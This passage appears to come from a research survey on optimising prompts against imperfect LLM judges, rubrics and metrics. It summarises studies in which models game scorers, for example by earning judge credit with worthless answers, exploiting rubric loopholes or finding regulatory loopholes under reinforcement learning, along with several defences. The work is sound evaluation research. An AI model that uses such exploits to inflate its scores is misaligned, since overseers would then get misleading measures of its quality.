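But the method in the last row also came from GEPA. An early search produced a prompt telling the judge to list every fact and check each one. It seemed useless because the test settings left the judge no room to reason. When the judge could reason, the same prompt detected more omissions than any other usable method. The other searches may have failed partly because of those settings too.

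Checking facts one by one has a similar weakness to a coverage checklist. A simple version that listed about 62 facts per consultation wrongly flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no sensible note includes everything. The two better methods avoid most of these false alarms but still miss more than 60% of omissions, so a prompt that raised its brevity score by dropping facts would often go undetected.

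### Choosing between similar outputs

A judge can agree well with reference scores overall and still be poor at picking the best output for a given input. For example, a judge might give every summary of a clear article 8 and every summary of a muddled article 4. If summaries of the clear article are better on average, the judge's scores will correlate with human ratings, but they don't distinguish a good summary of either article from a bad one.

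Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this pattern in 5,000 requests with four answers each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Landesberg measured the practical value of the judge's choices by

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best answer} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

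GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, when guessing would have achieved about 25%.

Prompt optimisers face this harder task because they compare prompts on the same articles. A judge whose scores reflect only how easy each article is to summarise doesn't help them choose between prompts. Averaging over many articles reduces only the judge's random mistakes.

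Choices improved with better judges. On a sample of 500 requests, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 18.6% of the possible gain, Claude Sonnet 4 47.7% and GPT-5.2 69.4%. The reference scores only approximate quality, so these figures may not match readers' judgements.

The usual ways of testing and correcting judges can fail to reveal or fix the problem. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82, although it was no better at telling the good answers apart. Rescaling the judges' scores to match the reference scores improved their overall correlation by about 23% but did not improve their choices, because a rescaling that preserves the order can't change which answer scores highest.

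GPT-5 gave tied scores in about two-thirds of comparisons, and these ties made up many of its failures. In a test with pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. This result favours methods such as PrefPO that rely on paired comparisons. However, in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, direct comparisons did worse than separate scores.

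### Rubrics that reward gaming answers

Developers increasingly have a model write the rubric too. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, so an honest response has to explain what is missing. One model wrote a rubric, a second wrote an answer intended to score highly on it, and a third used the rubric to score that answer and an honest one. A rubric failed if the gaming answer scored at least as high as the honest one and a final check found that the gaming answer went beyond the evidence.

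One question required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. The rubric still gave full credit for "0.0%", although a lack of trials doesn't prove that the drug never works. The gaming answer scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 such questions. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest failure rate, although it also wrote the gaming answers and made the final check. On 45 questions selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, failure rates were 36% to 98%. Instructing three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their failure rates on these questions, but only to 22% to 49%.

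When rubrics were based on written statements of what an honest answer could claim, they failed on none of the 45. This suggests generated rubrics have room to improve. But the final check used the same statements, which partly explains the perfect result.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics that apply to many requests. They counted a gaming answer as successful if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 on a criterion and another model confirmed that it violated the criterion's purpose. Between 30% and 52% of attempts succeeded, depending on the source of the rubric. After they rewrote one rubric's criteria to close loopholes, the share of successful attempts against it fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. These rates are approximate because, in a calibration test, people agreed with only 72.7% of the violations that the confirming model reported.

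Both projects test scorers more harshly than ordinary prompt tuning does, because their attacking model reads the rubric and is instructed to exploit it, whereas most optimisers only try to raise the score. Still, Wahi's optimiser found the terms that its judge rewarded most without being told to game the judge.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives no comparable rate of gaming, but its results on optimisation are more hopeful. Its program drafts a rubric, adds criteria for faults the draft overlooks, and removes criteria that a weak or evasive answer could meet. Over two rounds, the correlation between the program's rankings and those from expert-written rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.428.

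They then trained a small Qwen model on these rubrics and tested it on new health questions with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 20.5% higher than before training and also beat a model trained on a competing method's rubrics. Optimising an imperfect rubric can therefore improve performance on a separate measure. However, the physicians' rubrics might share some loopholes with the generated ones, and no person rated the answers directly.

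### Panels and combined scores

Several flawed judges can be better than one if their mistakes differ. Suppose that each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The average of $m$ judges then has an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of eight judges reduces the typical error by 65% if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 25%, and even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the error by no more than 29%. The inflation in the score of an optimiser's winning prompt shrinks in the same proportion, because it depends on the size of the random errors.

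Biases that all the judges share are worse, because averaging doesn't reduce them. If every judge adds half a point for a confident tone, the panel's average includes the same half point. An optimiser that makes every summary sound more confident will gain that half point however many judges there are.

For this reason, repeating one judge adds little. In the clinical notes, asking a judge eight times instead of once increased the share of correctly ordered pairs by an average of 3.6 percentage points across four designs. Pooling criteria from several drafts by the same model can help more. When Tkachenko and colleagues combined five draft rubrics, the correlation with expert rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.402. But the combined rubric averaged 103 criteria, and their refined rubrics did better with 32.

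In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced gaming but did not eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made the same errors. Ensembles worked better when their models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training.

Models from different companies should make less similar errors, but a panel of them still needs a rule for disagreements. Qin and colleagues gave the same 45 gaming answers to three models for the final check, leaving the rubrics and scores unchanged. Claude Opus 5 counted 15 successful attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol 34. The other two models also counted all 15 that Claude did. A panel that required unanimous agreement would report 15 attacks, while one that needed only one model to count an attack would report at least 34. The experiment can't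 show which count is closer to the truth, because all three models used the same written statements of what an answer could claim.

Letting any one judge reject an output is the strictest rule, but it can reject more good outputs. Suppose three judges each miss 30% of false summaries and wrongly reject 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, only 2.7% of false summaries get past all three, but the panel rejects 27% of true ones. If all three miss the same false summaries, 30% still get through.

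The same logic applies to combining different kinds of score. The question-answering scores protected readability because they penalised some of the nonsense that ROUGE-L rewarded. Another word-overlap score would have protected it much less, because it would share many of ROUGE-L's errors.

### Accurate on ordinary outputs, vulnerable on optimised ones

A scorer's accuracy depends on which outputs it has to score. If outputs fall into types, and the scorer is wrong about a share $e_t$ of type $t$, its overall error rate is

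$$E = \sum_t p_t e_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of outputs that belong to type $t$. Improving the scorer lowers some of the $e_t$. An optimiser changes the $p_t$, and it tends to increase the types that the scorer overrates.

Suppose that 1% of ordinary summaries reverse the main point while keeping the reference's phrases, and that a judge misses 90% of these. If it is wrong about 3% of all other summaries, its overall error rate is 3.9%, which looks excellent. If an optimiser then finds a prompt for which 60% of summaries reverse the main point in this way, the same judge's error rate rises to 55%.

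For the rubrics that Roy and colleagues tested, accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to this risk. For each rubric, the table gives the share of human preferences that judges predicted correctly, the agreement between three judges (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), and the share of gaming attempts that succeeded.

| Source of the rubric | Human preferences predicted | Agreement between judges | Successful gaming |
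|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 68.7% | 0.32 | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | 68.2% | 0.58 | 33.0% |
| CritiQ | 68.1% | 0.36 | 43.9% |
| AutoRule | 68.2% | 0.51 | 50.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 67.5% | 0.56 | 51.7% |
| PReMISE, first version | 65.0% | 0.53 | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, selected for accuracy | 68.6% | 0.50 | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, rewritten to resist gaming | 64.9% | 0.52 | 36.0% |

AgentEval and AutoRule predicted preferences equally well, but gaming succeeded 1.5 times as often with AutoRule. Agreement between judges was no better at predicting gaming. AgentEval and Inverse CAI both had fairly high agreement, yet their gaming rates were 33.0% and 51.7%. Auto-Rubric's low gaming rate may be misleading, because its criteria applied to only about 3% of requests.

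The last three rows show that changes to the criteria also affect accuracy and resistance to gaming differently. Selecting criteria that matched human preferences raised accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered gaming by 3.2. Rewriting criteria to close loopholes lowered gaming by 10.4 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. A developer who kept improving the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers could therefore leave most of its loopholes open.

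To measure robustness, people have to rate outputs that optimisation has produced. Stiennon and colleagues sent raters new summaries from the models they were training, then retrained the reward model on the enlarged set of comparisons. With the bridge summariser, the developer would need to check summaries from the winning prompt against their articles, add any errors the judge missed to the judge's test cases, and repeat the check after the next round of tuning. Checking another 200 summaries from the original prompt might not reveal the problem, because they might contain no reversed decisions.

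## Is tuning a prompt less prone to gaming than training or selecting outputs?

A developer can optimise against a flawed judge without changing the prompt, either by training the model on the judge's scores or by using best-of-n, which samples *n* outputs for each request and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Tuning the prompt looks safer than either, because people can read a prompt before they use it and go back to the old version if it fails. Training changes billions of parameters that nobody can read, and best-of-n uses the judge's scores to choose the output for every request.

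*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) examines this intuition mathematically and finds that no method is safest for every scorer. The risk of gaming depends largely on how easily a method can reach outputs that the scorer overrates, and these outputs may be close to what the model already writes.

### Distance from the starting behaviour

Wahi calls the score that a method optimises the proxy reward, $\hat{R}$, and the quality of the work the task reward, $R$. Averaged over requests and over the outputs of a system $\pi$, they become $\hat{J}(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)$. The gap between them is

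$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

A large gap is not harmful in itself. If a judge adds one point to every output, the gap is 1, but the judge still ranks the outputs correctly and an optimiser can safely follow it. The change in the gap since the start, $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$, is more informative than its size, provided that both rewards use the same scale.

To measure how far a system has moved from its starting behaviour $\pi_0$, Wahi uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

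$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To compute $D$, we take the outputs $y$ that the new system produces for requests $x$, work out how many times as likely each has become, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If nothing has changed, $D$ is 0. If every output that the new system produces has become twice as likely, $D$ is log 2, or 0.69. The penalty that Stiennon and colleagues added when they trained their summariser is, on average, a multiple of $D$.

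Suppose that the scorer's error on a single output, $\hat{R} - R$, always falls within a range of width $M$. Then

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}$$

For example, suppose that 1% of bridge summaries reverse the council's decision and a new prompt raises this to 10%, without otherwise changing the mix. The judge gives these summaries 1 when they deserve 0 and scores all the others correctly, so $M$ is 1. The divergence is

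$$0.1 \log\frac{0.10}{0.01} + 0.9 \log\frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 0.14$$

and the formula allows the gap to grow by up to 0.27. It actually grows by 0.09. Once $D$ reaches 2, the formula tells a developer nothing, because it then allows a change of $M$, and the gap can never change by more than that anyway.

For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 0.64 for four samples and 1.84 for 16, and it passes 2 at 20 samples, so the two formulas together give no guarantee to a developer who picks from 20 or more outputs. Prompts have no limit of this kind. A cap on length makes the number of possible prompts finite, but it doesn't limit how far any one of them moves the model.

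### Why the nearer system can be the more exploitable one

If training could reproduce the effect of every prompt up to a certain length, it could reproduce the effect of the most misleading one, so the largest gap possible with training would be at least as large as the largest gap possible with those prompts. But someone would have to show that a particular training method can reproduce all those effects, and Wahi doesn't assume that it can. It may also be that no practical search would find the worst case.

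When neither set of behaviours contains the other, distance poorly predicts the gap between expected score and true value. In Wahi's counterexample, all three possible outputs are worthless, but the scorer gives 1 to the second and 0 to the others. The gap is therefore the probability of the second output.

| System | First output | Second output | Third output | Divergence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
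| Starting point | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Farther system | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Nearer system | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The farther system has moved about 20 times as far as the nearer one, but away from the overrated output. A method that could reach only the starting point and the farther system would have a worst-case gap of 0.333, compared with 0.400 for one limited to the starting point and the nearer system. All the outputs are worthless, so the example shows a scorer becoming more misleading but doesn't show the outputs getting worse.

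### Five possible outputs

Wahi's longer illustration, with five outputs and two scorers, does show the work getting worse. The results are exact calculations from invented probabilities, not experiments on language models.

| Output | Starting probability | Task reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
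| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average task reward starts at 0.3085. Scorer A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Scorer B overrates output a, which is worthless and makes up half of all outputs.

The stand-in for training can move probability freely among the five outputs. It multiplies each starting probability by $e^{\lambda \hat{R}}$, with $\lambda$ rising to 20, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The stand-in for prompting multiplies the probabilities by $e^{tf}$, where $f$ is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the five outputs and $t$ must stay between −2 and 2. It can therefore shift probability only towards a or towards e, and can't single out c. The table gives the average task reward when each method reaches its limit.

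| Method | Scorer A: error on rare outputs | Scorer B: error on a common output |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Limited, prompt-like | 0.603 | 0.042 |
| Flexible, training-like | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Best of 4,096 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

With scorer A, the intuition about prompts holds. Best-of-n does better at first, reaching 0.680 with eight samples, but with 100 samples it falls to 0.290, below the starting point. It falls because best-of-n selects e whenever e appears. Since e appears once in 200 outputs, eight samples include it 4% of the time and 100 samples include it 39% of the time.

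The prompt-like method avoids this collapse mainly because the limit on $t$ stops it early. If the developer kept going until $t$ reached 4, this protection would disappear, and the same formula would give a task reward of 0.398.

With scorer B, the limit hardly helps. The prompt-like method moves much less than it did with scorer A, with a divergence of 0.44 instead of 1.22, but the task reward falls by 86%. The overrated output was already common, so a small shift was enough to make it dominate. The gap grows by 0.385, close to the 0.444 that the square-root formula allows. With scorer A, it grows by only 0.198, although the formula allows 0.782.

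A developer would probably catch scorer B's error more easily, because about 25 outputs in an ordinary sample of 50 would show it. The same sample would have a 78% chance of containing no example of e. Heavy selection or training can therefore expose errors that ordinary checks miss, and even light tuning can exploit an error that nobody checked for.

The prompt-like method is only a convenient family of distributions, and Wahi does not claim that real prompts work this way. A real instruction might single out the best output or the worst.

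### Curves from training and selection

The familiar picture of overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising after the quality has peaked, comes from training and selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked what the large one thought of the results. Its score fitted these curves:

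$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = \sqrt{D}\,\bigl(\alpha - \beta\sqrt{D}\bigr), \qquad R_{\text{training}} = \sqrt{D}\,\bigl(\alpha' - \beta' \log\sqrt{D}\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ set how quickly the score rises at first, and $\beta$ and $\beta'$ set how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. On the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at a quarter of the divergence at which it returns to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using up to 1,000 samples per request, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

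Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did, both in improving the outputs and in making them worse. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, partly because a tiny but well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly. So even a reliable measurement showing that tuned prompts stay close to the original model would not prove that prompt tuning is safer than training.

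How far it is safe to go also depends on the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the real gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log N, D)}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons. Moving the model much further than $\log N$ brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. More data helps only slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log N$. Neither study included prompt tuning, so we don't know whether tuned prompts follow similar curves.

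A more recent training experiment shows why the model's initial behaviour matters. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with an LLM judge as its only source of reward. Several of the judges they used accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each trick, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it before this training by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and works 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step, while one that always works but appears in 0.1% of answers is rewarded about once every four steps.

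In 12 of the main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge, and each time it started with the trick that had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that trick in only six of these runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained one. Three control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A loophole may therefore go unexploited for a long time during training if the model rarely produces an answer that uses it.

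A prompt optimiser could get past this obstacle in one step, because a single instruction can put a rare phrase into every answer. In Wahi's field report, an instruction did this with a preamble of terms the judge scored highly. Reinforcement learning could have rewarded that preamble only after the model had produced something like it by chance. Prompt tuning may therefore find some loopholes faster than training does, although Lyu and colleagues did not test prompts.

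### Comparisons of performance and comparisons of gaming

Published comparisons of prompt tuning and training mostly measure performance. *GEPA* compares its optimiser with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, the average score rose from 45.2 to 48.9 with GRPO and to 54.9 with GEPA. GEPA used about 3,900 trial runs per task on average, and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO did better on competition maths, scoring 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0. The results show that prompt tuning can be efficient, but the comparison didn't test whether either method gained by exploiting a scorer.

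*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) also measured performance. Its optimiser keeps a single prompt, which a teacher model revises after reading the results of trial runs. The optimiser matched or beat GEPA with fewer runs, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games, GRPO still did better on some tasks that were hard to improve through prompts. A stronger teacher could presumably also find a scorer's weaknesses sooner, but testing that would need a separate measurement.

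Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured gaming in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They gave a Qwen3 model simulated regulations and a points system, without asking it to look for loopholes. In one simulation, a traveller earned points for saving money on air fares, and the trained model proposed booking a connecting flight and skipping the last leg. The researchers counted how many known loopholes each method found with the same number of attempts.

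The historical set has 32 real regulations with their later amendments removed. The synthetic set has 20 invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the fictional set moves those 20 to imaginary worlds. IterPrompt adds a description of each closed loophole to the prompt and asks again. EvoPrompt has a model combine and alter earlier candidates.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
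|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| IterPrompt | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |

Training found the most loopholes in real regulations, while best-of-n found the most in fictional ones. Best-of-n found many more of the planted loopholes after the researchers moved them to imaginary worlds, so the setting affected the ranking. The 25-fold advantage the paper reports for training over IterPrompt is actually a 25-point difference on a single example about social-media engagement.

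A model trained on the historical regulations found over 15 percentage points more loopholes in each of the other sets than models trained directly on those sets. The table doesn't include this result, which would put the model ahead of every method listed, though the figure comes from its best checkpoint. Training can apparently teach a general skill at finding loopholes, so an exploited score is more worrying when it results from training than from a single bad instruction.

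In three of the historical simulations, the model found 70% of the loopholes when trained without any safeguard. A KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its starting behaviour, changed that share only marginally. The most effective safeguard, making the model's outputs less varied during training, lowered it to 57%.

These results are only indirect evidence about tuned prompts. IterPrompt doesn't keep whichever prompt scores best, and the loopholes were in regulations that the model could read, not in a system that scored its writing. The count also measures how many loopholes a method finds, but a developer may care more about how often one bad habit appears in ordinary use.

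Another comparison suggests that reinforcement learning can make exploitation much more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of cheating with tools on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the task 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version tuned by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the survey treats the result as suggestive. It also doesn't show what a prompt optimiser would have done with the same rewards.

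### Reading a prompt and predicting its effects

The best argument for tuning prompts is that people can read them and delete the parts that encourage gaming, whereas a trained model's weights contain no such text. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* describes tests of GEPA in three settings whose rewards were deliberately easy to exploit. The winning prompts described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour while preserving its legitimate gains.

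The researchers also worked on shortening the prompts, because unhelpful instructions made them harder to interpret. TextGrad's long prompts in Singhal and colleagues' comparison show how much clutter ordinary tuning can add. An exploit is even harder to notice when it looks like sensible advice. The instruction "Keep the article's own phrases" is readable, but a reviewer would have to know how ROUGE-L works to see the problem.

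Reading a prompt can also mislead people about why it scores well. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) used GEPA to tune the instructions for a model that asks questions. The winning prompt seemed to be 87% better, but on 24 fresh tasks its advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The original prompt did just as well when padded with meaningless text to the same length, so the extra length, rather than the new instructions, accounted for any improvement.

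For the same reason, restricting the edits to a prompt does not limit how much the model's behaviour can change. An experiment in *GEPA* shows this most clearly by using the optimiser to make a prompt worse. The new prompt still had to contain everything the model needed and could not contradict the task. The search added a few harmless facts, such as that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

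These figures also give a minimum for how far the edit moved the model. If we only distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the divergence is

$$0.10 \log\frac{0.10}{0.76} + 0.90 \log\frac{0.90}{0.24} \approx 0.99$$

and taking account of the full text could only increase it. Best-of-n with six samples can't exceed 0.96. A few sentences of trivia therefore moved the model further than picking the best of six outputs could. The optimiser was looking for such a prompt, so the result doesn't tell us how often ordinary edits have large effects, but it does show that short and innocent-looking ones can.

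Limits on editing can also fail in more practical ways. Wahi points out that one permitted edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up. A program that may change two instructions per round can make 100 changes in 50 rounds and stay within the limit. Even a short instruction can contain an identifier copied from a test case. Wahi still recommends such limits because they make each change easier to review, but advises developers to track the total change and test the model's behaviour on separate cases.

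Measuring the full divergence is often impractical, because companies that host models may not reveal output probabilities. A developer can still measure particular features of the outputs before and after an edit, such as the share of summaries that give a reason for the decision. A large change in any of these features is a warning that the edit changed the outputs more than its length suggests.

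### From the prompt to the training data

Developers often combine these methods, and an exploit can pass from one to the next. Suppose again that 1% of bridge summaries reverse the council's decision, and that a tuned prompt raises this to 10% by encouraging the model to copy phrases. The developer then generates eight summaries per article and keeps the one with the highest ROUGE-L score. If a false summary wins whenever one is present, the share of false summaries becomes

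$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

Without the tuned prompt, the same selection would have produced 8%. If the developer later trains a model to imitate the selected summaries, the model may learn to reverse decisions about as often as they do, even with the original prompt.

Checking each step separately can make the total change look smaller than it is. If we count only whether a summary is false, the prompted system diverges from the original by 0.14, and selection produces a divergence of 0.67 from the prompted system. The final system diverges from the original by 1.94, more than twice the sum of those two figures. The limit for best-of-n applies only to the selection step, so a developer who relied on it would overlook the change the prompt had already made.

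An instruction that exploits a judge could presumably also transfer to other models through the prompt alone, as easily as a useful instruction does. Chang and Chen found that their tuned prompts brought similar gains when used unchanged with other models, especially within the same family. In *GEPA*, prompts tuned for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points.

A developer can easily go back to an old prompt if the newer prompt's outputs haven't been used as training data. Once they have, the developer has to find the affected examples, remove them and train the model again. Wahi therefore recommends recording which prompt and scorer were used to produce each example, and testing the combined system even if every part has passed its own tests.
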